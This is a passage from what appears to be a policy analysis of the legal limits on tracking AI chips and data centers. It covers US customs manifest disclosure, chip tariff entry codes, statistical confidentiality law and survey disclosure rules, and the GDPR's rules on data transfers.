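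In *Gilda Industries, Inc. v. United States Customs & Border Protection Bureau* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let CBP withhold even the names and addresses of certain importers, because competitors could combine them with public data and cause substantial harm. The Supreme Court has since dropped the requirement to show such harm, which strengthens CBP's position. A research group that asked for the names of companies importing AI servers would almost certainly lose in court.

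### The public part of a ship manifest

Section 1431(c), in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, lists what the public may see:

- the names and addresses of the shipper and of the importer or consignee
- the general character of the cargo
- the number of packages and their gross weight
- the ship or carrier, and the ports of loading and discharge
- the country of origin
- any trademarks on the goods or packages

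The government must withhold classified information, and it can withhold the record of a single shipment if disclosure would probably lead to injury or property damage. Since 2024 it has also had to remove personal details such as passport numbers.

Section 103.31 of the customs regulations (eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports*) sets the rules for getting this information. Accredited journalists may examine the manifests. Others may request information from the manifests or buy a daily file, which CBP still offers on CD-ROM at the cost of production. The file has 22 fields, including a description of the goods and the container number.

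An importer can keep its name and address out of the public record by sending CBP a certification, without having to show that disclosure would hurt its business. The certification lasts two years, is renewable, and can also cover the names of the importer's suppliers. The rest stays public. If the 500 servers in the earlier example had come by sea, an outsider could still have learned that 500 packages weighing 85 tonnes had arrived from Taiwan, but not who had bought them.

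Manifests for outbound ships reveal less. Journalists may copy the exporter's name and the destination but not the foreign consignee's name, which would be the most useful detail for someone looking for smuggled chips.

### Panjiva v. Customs and Border Protection

Panjiva and ImportGenius, two companies that sell trade data, wanted the same information about air cargo. In January 2015 ImportGenius asked CBP for the public portions of every inbound aircraft manifest from the first seven months of 2014. CBP refused in October 2016 and rejected the company's appeal eleven months later. In January 2017 Panjiva asked for only five days of manifests, from December 2016. Both companies sued in October 2017, before CBP had answered Panjiva.

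The Second Circuit's decision in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020) depended on two amendments that Congress passed three months apart. The Tariff Act of 1930 required every arriving "vessel" to have a manifest, and its definition of "vessel" excluded aircraft. In 1984 Congress made some of the information in "such manifest" public. In July 1996 an anti-counterfeiting law changed that phrase to "such vessel or aircraft manifest". A Senate committee had called the distinction between sea and air cargo "unwarranted and out-of-date".

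That October, Congress passed a technical corrections law that called for replacing "such manifest" with "a vessel manifest". But the July amendment had already inserted "vessel or aircraft" between the two words, so the phrase "such manifest" no longer appeared. The editors of the U.S. Code tried to include both changes and printed "a vessel vessel or aircraft manifest", with a footnote reading "So in original".

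The companies argued that the government's reading made the clause's other references to aircraft and airports pointless. The judges agreed, but said the companies' reading made the whole October amendment pointless. The companies also relied on the presumption that Congress does not repeal laws by implication. The judges answered that Congress had tried to remove the aircraft wording explicitly, "if sloppily". They settled the question with a Senate Finance Committee report, which said that the October amendment limited the clause to vessel manifests. The court wrote that Congress may reverse itself, and it held that the law requires disclosure only for ships.

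The decision binds federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and a trial judge in Minnesota had reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. A data company could bring the same claim elsewhere, before judges who give committee reports less weight. It would still have to explain what the October amendment accomplished, which Panjiva did not do convincingly.

The companies had dropped their separate FOIA claims, so the appeals court did not decide whether Exemption 4 protects air manifests. CBP's regulations treat advance data on air, rail and truck cargo as exempt unless the owner agrees in writing to its release. They give the same protection to importers' security filings for sea cargo.

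### How much arrives by air or truck

US air imports of data center equipment rose from about 29,000 tonnes in January 2026 to 107,000 tonnes in July, according to figures from the consultancy Aevean cited in 虎嗅网's *从电商包裹到高科技货物，全球空运的增长引擎变了* (2026). Those totals include network equipment and computer parts, but air imports of servers alone rose 255% in the first half of the year.

On the trade routes where US imports grew, air carried $174 billion of the $213 billion increase, or 82%, according to International Air Transport Association figures for April to December 2025 reported by Food Logistics. The figures cover all goods, though the association named servers among the equipment behind the growth in air cargo.

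Some AI hardware travels by sea. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reported that data center developers ship server racks in containers and use air freight for the smallest and most valuable goods, such as semiconductors.

Truck cargo is the other large gap in the public record. The United States imported $251 billion of computers and related equipment in 2025, of which Mexico supplied $89.9 billion, slightly more than Taiwan (Opportimes, 2026). Trucks carried 73.6% of all US freight trade with Mexico by value that year (Air Freight News). Some of the servers shipped from Mexico may originally come from Taiwan, since Mexico imports tens of billions of dollars' worth of Taiwanese servers (S&P Global, 2026). A victory for Panjiva would not have made truck records public, because the disputed clause mentioned only vessels and aircraft.

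None of these figures measures the share of AI servers that arrives by ship, but together they suggest that it is a minority.

### Whether the 2026 chip tariff made entries more precise

A tariff that took effect on January 15, 2026 made import entries more precise for a few AI chips. President Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and on products containing them. It exempted several uses within the United States, including data centers, research, repairs and startups.

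Importers claim an exemption by adding a code to the entry. The filing instructions, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, created nine codes for goods under three tariff subheadings that cover computers and their parts. One code is for taxed chips, one is for goods outside the tariff's technical limits, and each of the other seven is for an exempt use. The data center code applies only to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work.

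A chip falls within the limits if its total processing performance (TPP) is between 14,000 and 17,500 and its memory bandwidth is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. A second pair of ranges covers somewhat faster chips. A White House fact sheet named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as the targets, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. The makers' specifications show that few other chips fall within the limits.

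| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the tariff's limits? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

An entry for H200s can show both the class of chip and its intended use, which no import entry showed before. B200s are newer and much faster, but their importers can use the same code as importers of ordinary computer parts. Both that code and the exemption codes are duty-free, so importers have little reason to choose carefully between them.

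The code for taxed chips may be more useful to investigators. A company that pays the duty has not claimed any of the exemptions for American uses, so it may plan to send the chips abroad. The National Law Review warned companies that bring H200s into the United States for re-export to China to budget for the tariff. If the 500 servers had contained H200s, the seller would have owed 25% of their import value, with no refund when it sent them on to Malaysia. BIS could look for these entries and check for matching export licenses.

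Ordinary trade statistics do not supply the missing detail. In *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the tariffs, used Census Bureau data on digital processing units imported from Mexico. From 2019 to 2025, the number of units fell by 9%, but the average value per unit rose by a factor of about 3.5. Someone who counted only units would have concluded that less computing equipment was arriving.

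The codes may change. Commerce was due to give the President an update on the market for data center chips by July 1, 2026, and had not published it as of late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The data center exemption was still under review in October, according to CCIA. A broader tariff could bring newer chips under the detailed codes. It could also tax all servers at one rate, so importers would have no reason to report which chips are inside.

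### Sharing entries with other agencies

Import entries are easier for federal agencies to obtain than license files. CBP asks every importer the same questions, so section 3510 allows it to share the answers, and import entries do not appear to be subject to a restriction like ECRA's case-by-case clause. The customs regulations also provide that their limits on producing records for lawsuits should not impede "appropriate disclosure" to law enforcement and regulatory agencies, but this provision does not override the Trade Secrets Act or other confidentiality laws.

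The proclamation orders the Secretary of Commerce to keep monitoring semiconductor imports, so BIS or CAISI could also reasonably request entries to help with that work. Because the order covers only imports, it would not by itself justify a database of every AI chip in the country.

Advance data on air cargo may be used for fewer purposes. The Trade Act of 2002, at 19 U.S.C. 1415, limits its use to cargo safety and security, smuggling prevention and related risk assessment. Tracing diverted chips fits those purposes, but counting lawfully imported ones probably does not, so an agency that wants a count should request import entries instead.

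CBP's commissioner may also exchange information with foreign customs and law enforcement agencies when this is necessary for an investigation, if the recipient promises to keep the information confidential and use it only for law enforcement. Malaysia's customs service could ask for the outbound air manifest for the 500 servers, but its trade ministry would probably have to make the request through customs.

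### What outsiders use instead

Outside researchers can buy ship manifest data from companies such as Panjiva, Datamyne and ImportGenius, which International Trade Today's *manifest confidentiality* lists as frequent users of the records. Civil society groups already search this data for signs of forced labor, according to Trade Law Daily's *Manifest Confidentiality*. Customs records from other countries can reveal more about AI servers, because some list the seller, buyer, model, quantity and price.

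In October 2024, Bloomberg used such records, from the trade data companies ImportGenius and NBD, to trace AI servers from India to Russia. It found that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained up to 8,888 chips.

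The price makes the records more believable, because it works out at about $270,000 per server, which is reasonable for a machine with eight advanced chips and far too high for an ordinary one. The model name is weaker evidence, because Dell sells the XE9680 with several kinds of AI chip. A researcher would need a fuller description of the goods to know which kind went to Russia.

Commercial records, like official ones, are based on what companies declared, so a smuggler can describe servers as something else or name a shell company as the buyer. Adding up records from several countries can also count the same machine more than once, for example when it enters India and again when it leaves. Commercial records are therefore better for following a particular seller or server model than for estimating how many chips a country has. Finding no records is also poor evidence that no chips arrived.

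Since 2022, section 135AA of India's Customs Act has made publishing details of importers, exporters and their goods a crime punishable by up to six months in prison, unless the law requires publication. If India enforced that section strictly against data sellers, researchers could lose the kind of records that exposed the shipments to Russia.

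## Survey answers and published totals under statistical-confidentiality law

Import entries record servers as they arrive, but the government keeps no running count of the AI chips installed in American data centers and would have to ask the owners to get one. Statistical agencies can do that, but two laws reserve the answers for statistical use. Section 9 of title 13 covers the Census Bureau, and the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) covers any federal agency that collects information under a statistical pledge. Neither law lets an official release a company's answers by finding that the national interest requires it, as the Commerce Secretary can with license files and export declarations. The agencies can publish totals, but may have to withhold even a national total if one company accounts for most of it.

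### What the laws promise to respondents

Section 9 bars everyone in the Commerce Department from using a company's answers for anything other than the statistical purposes for which it supplied them, and from publishing anything that identifies one establishment's data. Only sworn employees may examine individual reports, according to the text in the Census Bureau's *Title 13*. BIS and the Census Bureau are both in the department, but even a sworn BIS investigator could use the answers only for statistics.

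CIPSEA gives similar protection to answers collected by other agencies. Congress first passed it in 2002, and a revised version became law in January 2019. It applies when an agency acquires information under a pledge of confidentiality and "for exclusively statistical purposes", so its protection depends on a choice the agency makes before it sends out a form. Section 3572 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code restricts both the agency's use of the answers and their disclosure. A statistical agency must tell the public before it collects information for nonstatistical purposes.

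These restrictions are broad because of the definitions, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reprints in its *Memorandum of Understanding*, a template agreement for outside researchers. Information is in identifiable form if someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity "by either direct or indirect means", so deleting the company's name may not be enough. An entry for a 100,000-chip data center in a named county would identify its owner to most people in the industry.

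CIPSEA counts regulation, law enforcement and release under FOIA as nonstatistical purposes. BIS therefore can't use survey answers to decide which data centers to inspect, and an outside group can't obtain them with a FOIA request. But BIS can read the published totals like anyone else and base its policies on them.

An agency may disclose a company's answers for another use if the company gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. The last condition matters at the Census Bureau because section 9 has no similar exception allowing the bureau to give its copies to BIS. A willing company can more easily give BIS the same figures directly, which neither law prevents.

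Under CIPSEA, an official who knowingly and willfully discloses protected answers commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The same penalties apply to outside researchers whom an agency has sworn in as its agents. The maximum prison term under the Trade Secrets Act is only one year.

### St. Regis and the company's own copy

Statisticians have long argued that companies answer more fully and honestly when they don't expect a regulator to read their replies. Anderson and Seltzer's *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2005) traces the argument to the late nineteenth century and describes an early dispute over confidentiality. Census officials had promised manufacturers secrecy, but the Secretary of Commerce and Labor ordered the officials to show the returns to the Bureau of Corporations, an agency in the same department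 that investigated large companies. The census director refused, and the cabinet supported him.

Officials did not always keep promises to protect survey respondents. President Taft proclaimed before the 1910 census that no one could be harmed by answering, but during the First World War the government used the answers to investigate and prosecute draft dodgers. By 1929 Congress had written confidentiality into the census statute, though regulators kept asking for companies' answers.

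The Supreme Court considered one such request in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961). The Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether St. Regis's acquisitions had broken antitrust law, and it ordered the company to hand over its file copies of reports to the Census Bureau. The bureau had marked its form "Confidential" and promised on it that nobody could use the report for "taxation, investigation or regulation". It had also supplied the extra copy and instructed the company to keep it.

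According to the Supreme Court, federal agencies disagreed about whether the copies could be obtained through legal process. The Commerce Department, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of the Budget thought they could not, while the commission and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers thought they could. In an earlier case, *Dilger*, a federal appeals court had protected such copies, reasoning that the United States "has given its word and should be permitted to keep it".

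The Supreme Court ruled for the commission. Section 9 restricted the Secretary and other Commerce officials, so it did not apply when the commission asked the company itself, and assurances from the President and the Census Bureau could not extend it. The Court also relied on a provision that preserved other agencies' authority to collect information. A company therefore could not withhold information from the commission merely because it had already given it to the Census Bureau. Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, accused the government of "picayunish haggling over the scope of its promise".

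Congress amended the law the following year. The amendment, noted in the U.S. Code's *General Provisions*, prohibits other federal agencies from requiring companies to hand over the copies they keep of their census reports. It also makes those copies immune from legal process and bars their use as evidence without the company's consent.

The amendment protects a company's copy of its census form, but not the underlying facts. If a data center operator told the Census Bureau how much it spent on servers, BIS could not demand the operator's copy of that answer, but it could still use its own powers to ask for the purchase orders. A compute monitor with authority to question a company may therefore lose little by not seeing the company's census form, as long as the monitor knows which company to question.

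CIPSEA's confidentiality section has no matching rule for copies that companies keep. It restricts the collecting agency's officers, employees and agents, much as section 9 restricted Commerce officials in 1961. The reasoning in *St. Regis* could therefore let a regulator demand a company's copy of a form filed with another statistical agency. A company could object that this would defeat the purpose of the confidentiality pledge, but St. Regis made the same objection and lost.

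It is hard to say how much the promise of secrecy improves the answers. Congress states in CIPSEA's findings that declining trust harms the accuracy and completeness of statistics, but it cites no measurements. A company might answer a compulsory survey honestly even if regulators could read it, but its incentive to lie is stronger when the true answer could incriminate it. For example, an operator that had bought smuggled chips would have good reason to leave them off a form that BIS could see, and somewhat less reason if BIS could not see it.

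### Baldrige and requests from outside

The Supreme Court applied section 9 strictly again in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982). The 1980 census had shown population losses in Essex County, New Jersey, and in Denver. Both governments believed that census workers had recorded occupied homes as vacant, and they wanted the bureau's address lists to prove it. Essex County filed a FOIA request, and Denver sought the information through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other.

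Their requests were about as sympathetic as such requests can be. The county wanted addresses, not completed questionnaires, and planned to use them only to check the count. The trial judge in its case had required everyone who saw the list to swear secrecy. The judge in Denver's case had ordered names removed and allowed the data to be used only for adjusting the census.

The Court unanimously ruled against both governments. Section 9 gave the bureau no discretion to disclose the data, so Exemption 3 applied to the county's FOIA request. Congress had protected the raw data as well as the identities of the people who supplied it, and the county's statistical purpose made no difference. The Court also treated the confidentiality provisions as creating a privilege in civil litigation, so Denver could not get the list even if its case depended on the list.

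The Census Bureau would also refuse an outside group that asked for data center survey forms with the company names removed, even if the group promised to use them only to estimate the national stock of chips. The group would need either a published table or access through a program in which its researchers worked under the agency's control.

Section 9 gives congressional committees no special right of access like the one ECRA gives their chairs and ranking members. *Baldrige* did not decide whether a committee could enforce a subpoena for individual answers, and statisticians have resisted such demands before. Anderson and Seltzer repeat a story about Ethelbert Stewart, who headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the 1920s. When a committee chairman threatened to subpoena his records on car makers, Stewart supposedly replied that he would burn them first.

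### Records flow toward the statistical agencies

Statistical agencies cannot give a company's answers to investigators, but they can request records from the rest of the government. Section 3581 requires the head of each agency, "to the extent practicable", to make data available to any statistical agency that requests it for developing evidence. CIPSEA defines evidence as information produced by statistical work for a statistical purpose. An agency may refuse a request if a statute forbids the sharing or the intended use and leaves "no discretion on the issue". Congress can also exempt data in a later statute, but only by citing this provision specifically.

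Section 3581 gives a statistical agency a new argument for obtaining export license files. If the agency asked for every AI chip license each quarter, BIS might object that ECRA permits sharing with agencies outside enforcement only case by case. But that clause leaves the decision to BIS, so it does not appear to be the kind of absolute prohibition that section 3581 makes an exception for. Section 3581 also became law about five months after ECRA.

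BIS could argue that ECRA's specific clause prevails over this general law, as it could in the dispute over section 3510, or that a quarterly feed is not practicable. Still, the Census Bureau could request a defined set of license files with more confidence than CAISI could, because section 3581 creates a duty to share with statistical agencies, and CAISI is not one.

The Census Bureau could use the same section to request import entries from CBP for a statistical project. The advance data that airlines file would be harder to get, because CBP could argue that the Trade Act's limits on using that data leave the agency no discretion to supply it for a count of lawful imports.

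Once the Census Bureau has linked another agency's records to its survey answers, it can't send the linked file back for enforcement. Suppose it compares the license for the 500 servers with the seller's answers to a business survey and finds that the seller reported no foreign sales that year. The seller may have made a mistake, or the servers may never have gone to Malaysia. Census staff can investigate the difference to correct their statistics, but they can't tell BIS about it. BIS can still investigate the sale using its own license file, but it won't know from Census that the two records disagree.

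The ban therefore makes enforcement harder. It is less of a problem for producing an accurate national count, because statisticians can use the license files to find gaps in their survey and publish a better total.

### Sharing among statistical agencies

Section 3576 lets the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics exchange identifiable business data for statistical use under a written agreement that specifies the data, the purpose, the authorized staff and the security procedures. Employees who receive the data face the same penalties for disclosure as employees of the agency that collected it. If the law required companies to answer and they were not told that their answers might be shared, the agency supplying the data must publish the terms of the agreement and allow at least 60 days for comment.

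Congress had seen that this kind of sharing could produce more detailed statistics. An earlier law had let the agencies combine their data on foreign-owned companies, which raised the number of industries they could describe from 135 to more than 800 without requiring companies to supply more data.

A similar project could help with AI compute. The Census Bureau asks companies about capital spending in the United States, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis surveys multinational companies about their foreign affiliates. The agencies could compare the answers to better separate the equipment that cloud companies buy at home from what they buy abroad. One of the agencies would probably have to add a question to get a chip count rather than dollar amounts.

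The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency within the Department of Energy, is not among the three agencies that section 3576 authorizes to share business data with each other. EIA could still let Census Bureau analysts use the answers to its surveys for statistical work, because section 3572 restricts disclosure only for nonstatistical purposes. But the two agencies would need another arrangement, such as one that made the analysts EIA's agents.

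### Access for approved researchers

Academics and other outside researchers can sometimes work with the individual answers. Section 3583 requires a common application process across the statistical agencies, with published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal a refusal. State governments and the Congressional Budget Office may also apply. EIA's *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* sets out a plan to collect security paperwork from people seeking access to its data through this process.

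The Bureau of Labor Statistics template shows how closely an agency may supervise researchers. They swear to follow CIPSEA and complete confidentiality training every year. They work on the bureau's computer system from an approved room at their institution, and the room cannot be in a home or outside the United States. They may not try to identify a business, and if they recognize one by accident, they may not use what they have learned. The bureau reviews their results before anything leaves the system, and it can end their access at any time.

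These rules would allow some useful research on compute. A forecasting group might want to compare its satellite-based map of American data centers with an official survey. Under terms like these, it would need the agency's approval before linking the two, and it could not take the combined file away. It could probably publish its overall error, for example that it had missed 20% of the country's capacity, but it could not use the survey to add the missing sites to its map.

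CAISI's analysts could apply too, but their results would have to describe groups of respondents. They might, for example, estimate how much of the country's computing capacity is suitable for training large models. They could not use the answers to find out how many chips a particular developer has, because that would identify the respondent.

### The data center survey

On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every data center designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. The survey could become the best official source on American data centers. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 respondents, who would each spend almost nine hours a year on the form. EIA plans to start the survey in 2027, collecting data for 2026.

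The one-megawatt threshold is low enough to matter for AI. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so one megawatt could run roughly 100 servers, or 800 chips, which is just above the November rule's licensing threshold for Chinese customers. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the survey's definition covers groups of buildings that share power and cooling, so an operator could not avoid the survey by spreading its equipment across a campus.

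The survey may not count chips, however. EIA's notice refers to energy use and to "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", and Voltgrid News found no list of questions in it. When EIA (2026) launched the pilot studies in March, it had identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. Besides electricity figures, the pilot questions included energy sources, cooling and "server metrics". If the national form asks only about megawatts, an analyst would have to estimate how much of the power goes to AI chips and which chip models are in use.

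The notice also leaves open whether companies will have to answer. The pilots were voluntary because the White House budget office had approved them under a general clearance that required participation to be voluntary. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said it planned to develop a mandatory national survey after the pilots. It has reason to follow the full approval procedure, since in 2024 it used emergency authority to begin a survey of cryptocurrency miners and stopped after companies in the industry sued.

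EIA probably has the authority to make the survey compulsory. Its notices for other surveys, including one that appears with *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2023), cite section 772(b) of title 15, which requires businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to supply information that the government prescribes. A large data center easily fits that description. A letter published by Senator Warren's office in March also argued that EIA's statutory mandate calls for this kind of data.

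An agency's power to demand answers is separate from the rules on who may see them. Around 1990, the Justice Department asked EIA for data on individual oil companies while investigating alleged price-fixing. EIA refused, arguing that investigators should not use information it collected for statistics. Anderson and Seltzer report that the Justice Department concluded in March 1991 that its statute required EIA to give company data to any federal agency that requested the data for official use, including law enforcement. The investigation closed without the data, either before that conclusion or soon after. EIA's website still stated this disclosure policy in 2005.

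EIA can now avoid that result by collecting data under CIPSEA, as it proposes in the November notice. EIA would publish the results only in aggregate. If it gives respondents CIPSEA's confidentiality pledge, BIS will not be able to get a list of large data centers from the survey, however useful the list would be for finding smuggled chips. A later administrator could not withdraw the pledge for answers EIA had already received.

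The choice is not final, because the public may comment until January 26, 2027, and the budget office must still approve the form. An enforcement agency that wants facility-level data would have to object before the survey begins. EIA would have good reason to keep the statistical pledge, because companies might resist a new survey more strongly if BIS could read their answers. Dropping the pledge could serve enforcement better, but it might give EIA less reliable data.

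The pledge would apply only to what respondents tell EIA under it. Other officials could learn some of the same facts from electric utilities. 商傳媒 reports that on December 1, 2026, Congress passed a bill requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of the electricity industry. EIA already publishes much of that survey's data for individual utilities. If it publishes the new answers the same way, the public could learn more about a large data center from its power supplier's form than from the data center's own survey response.

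### Why a total can reveal one company's answer

Even a table with no company names can reveal a company's answer, because each company knows its own figure and can subtract it from the total. A statistical agency therefore tests how much a competitor could learn from a number before publishing it. One common test, the p-percent rule, measures how closely the second-largest company could estimate the largest company's figure.

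Suppose three companies have 80, 15 and 5 units, and the agency sets p at 10%. If it published the total of 100, the second company could subtract its own 15 and conclude that the largest company had no more than 85. That estimate is 5 units, or 6.25%, too high. The agency requires an error of at least 10%, or 8 units, so it suppresses the total.

In general, the agency adds up every company's figure except the two largest and suppresses the total if this remainder is less than p percent of the largest figure. Here the remainder is 5, which is below the threshold of 8. If the third company had 8 units instead, the agency could publish the total of 103.

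The rule uses the second-largest company because it can estimate the leader's figure most closely by subtracting its own figure from the total. The smallest company would subtract its 5 units and get 95, almost 19% above the leader's true figure. A total based on only one or two companies always fails the rule, because nothing remains after the agency subtracts their figures.

Agencies often keep the value of p secret. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics template, for example, the limits the bureau applies before publication are confidential. Someone who knew both the rule and its exact limit could use the fact that a number was missing to narrow the range of possible answers.

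### Complementary suppression

Hiding one number in a table rarely protects it if the table also contains totals. In the invented table below, three companies own all the AI chips in the eastern half of the country, and six other companies own 10,000 chips each in the west. Figures are in thousands of chips.

| Type of processor | East | West | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI chips | 100 | 60 | 160 |
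| Other processors | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

Only the figure for AI chips in the east fails the test. The national total of 160 passes because 65 units remain after excluding the two largest owners. But if the agency hid only the eastern figure, a reader could recover it by subtracting 60 from 160. Hiding the western figure as well would not help, since the reader could still recover the eastern figure by subtracting 200 from 300 in the first column.

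The agency has to hide all four figures inside the table and publish only the totals. Statisticians call the three extra deletions complementary suppression. A reader could then tell only that the east has between zero and 160,000 AI chips. Larger tables give the agency more choice about which numbers to remove, but they also contain more totals that readers could use to work out the hidden one.

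Time series have the same weakness. If an agency withheld the sales figure for one quarter and published the other three along with the annual total, anyone could calculate the missing quarter. The agency would also need to withhold a second quarter or the annual total.

### A market led by one chip designer

A survey of AI chip sales could fail the p-percent test at the national level. If one designer sold 80% of the chips, the next sold 15% and the rest sold 5%, the same shares as in the example, the agency would have to withhold the total. The monitor would then lose the most important number in the survey because of the same dominance that made the market worth watching. In most countries and quarters, the market would probably be even more concentrated.

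Surveying the chips' buyers could help. Suppose five data center operators own 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the country's AI chips. The three smallest operators together own 45%, far more than the 3% that the rule requires when p is 10. The agency could then publish the total number of chips, even if they all came from the same designer.

The agency would have more trouble publishing a breakdown by chip brand. CIPSEA's definition of a respondent includes a company that is "the subject of information requested", even if another company fills in the form, so the designer could argue that a count of its chips in American data centers reveals its sales. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing total computing performance or megawatts for all brands together. Those totals would also be more useful for comparing countries than a count of different kinds of chips.

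The leading designer could also consent to publication. In the 80, 15 and 5 example, the agency would then have to protect the second company from the first. The leader could subtract its own 80 from the total and conclude that the second company had at most 20. The total would pass because 20 is a third higher than the true figure of 15. But the leader would have little commercial reason to agree unless it already published similar figures.

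### Trade totals withheld at a company's request

For trade statistics, the Census Bureau instead uses what statisticians call passive confidentiality: it generally publishes the figures unless an exporter or importer asks it to withhold them because they reveal its business. Trade tables divide goods by commodity, country and month. As a result, many entries cover only a few shipments, and the tables would lose much of their detail if the bureau automatically removed every figure that failed a test like the p-percent rule.

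When a company makes a request, the bureau checks whether readers could work out its trade from the published figures. If they could, the bureau can suppress the quantity, combine several countries or merge the product with a broader category. It must also review the related totals, for the same reason as in a survey table.

The seller of the 500 servers would have a good case only if its shipments made up most of the published figure. The tariff category also includes ordinary servers, so other companies' exports to Malaysia might hide the sale. A narrower category for AI servers would give a compute monitor better data, but it would also make the seller's request more likely to succeed.

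A leading chip designer might similarly find it easy to show that a category limited to advanced AI chips reveals its exports. It would have a weaker case for suppressing figures on finished servers if several manufacturers exported them. An outside group can therefore get useful monthly data from trade statistics for years and then lose the country detail after a single confidentiality request.

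## Data-protection limits, and the rules on company records in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people rather than companies. Most owners of AI servers are companies, so the GDPR affects only a small part of the records a compute monitor would want. In both the EU and the United Kingdom, separate laws on customs and official statistics usually impose the stricter limits, because they also protect companies.

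### Personal data in compute records

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies to information about an identified or identifiable living person. Its preamble excludes data about companies and other legal persons, including their names and contact details. If a Frankfurt company imports 100 AI servers, the GDPR does not protect that fact, even if the company considers it sensitive.

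The customs declaration may also name the employee who filed it, and that name is personal data. The details of a sole trader who buys servers, or of an individual who rents chips through a cloud account, are personal data too. In a 2010 case about farm subsidies, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a company's name can also be personal data if it identifies the owner.

Customs records contain fairly little personal data. A draft of the EU's new customs code, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Letter from the chair of the European Parliament Committee* (2026), describes the data as largely non-personal, with the names of people acting for companies as the main exception. A monitor that only wants to count chips can delete those names without losing any information it needs. Deleting names from a cloud provider's customer list would be a greater loss to an investigator, who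 may be trying to identify the customer.

The GDPR does not cover national security work. A separate EU directive governs police and other authorities when they investigate crimes, and would often apply to customs officers pursuing a chip smuggler.

### Using personal data for a new purpose

The GDPR's purpose-limitation rule (Article 5(1)(b)) forbids an organization that collected personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. The article (reproduced by the Carter Center) treats further use for statistics as compatible if the user applies certain safeguards. A statistical office could rely on this provision to count a cloud provider's customers from billing records, but an investigator could not rely on it to look for suspicious customers.

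Other new uses are allowed if the person consents or a suitable law authorizes them. Otherwise, under Article 6(4), the organization holding the data must judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Thomas Helbing's *Principles Relating to Processing*, a lawyer's commentary, adds that it matters whether the person should reasonably have expected the new use.

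Suppose an AI safety agency asks a cloud company for the name of every individual who rented more than 100 AI chips last year. The company collected the names to bill its customers, who probably did not expect a government agency to receive them. The names are not especially sensitive, but the agency might investigate people on the list. Without a law to support it, the request would probably fail the test. Asking only for the number of such customers would not raise the same problem, because a total normally identifies no one.

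Even if the agency passed the Article 6(4) test, it would need its own legal ground for using the data, usually a statute that gives it the task. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* explains that Article 6(4) is not itself a legal ground.

Legislators can deal with most of these problems in advance. Article 23 lets the EU or a member state restrict several GDPR rights for reasons such as national security, crime prevention or an important economic interest. Article 6(4) allows laws that authorize a new use of data for the same reasons. Any such law must be necessary and proportionate, and a law under Article 23 must also specify details such as the kinds of data and the safeguards. A statute that required cloud companies to report their largest customers could probably meet these conditions, but a general power to share data "for AI safety" probably could not.

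### Bara and transfers between public bodies

The Court of Justice explained how specific such a law must be in *Bara* (2015). According to Kotula (2015), a European Commission legal officer writing in a personal capacity, the Romanian tax authority had given the national health insurance fund data on self-employed people's declared income, and the fund then demanded unpaid contributions from them. Smaranda Bara and many others challenged the transfer, partly because nobody had told them about it.

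The judges agreed with them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Persons whose personal data are subject to transfer and processing* (2015) summarizes the rule that public bodies must inform people before one body transfers their data to another. EU law allowed exceptions, but only through legislation. According to Agence Europe's *Prior notification needed if public administrative bodies share personal data*, the Romanian statute permitted the transfer without defining the data or the arrangements for sending it. Those details appeared only in a protocol between the two agencies.

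The Court was applying a 1995 directive that the GDPR has since replaced. The GDPR still requires the receiving body to notify the person, unless a law expressly provides for the transfer and protects the person's legitimate interests. A European agency that wants cloud customers' names from a tax office therefore can't rely solely on a memorandum between the two agencies. American agencies have more freedom with business records, because section 3510 authorizes transfers in general terms and doesn't require them to notify the company.

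Companies cannot rely on *Bara*, because the data-protection directive would not have applied if the Romanian tax authority had transferred only the returns of incorporated businesses.

### Valsts ieņēmumu dienests and demands to private companies

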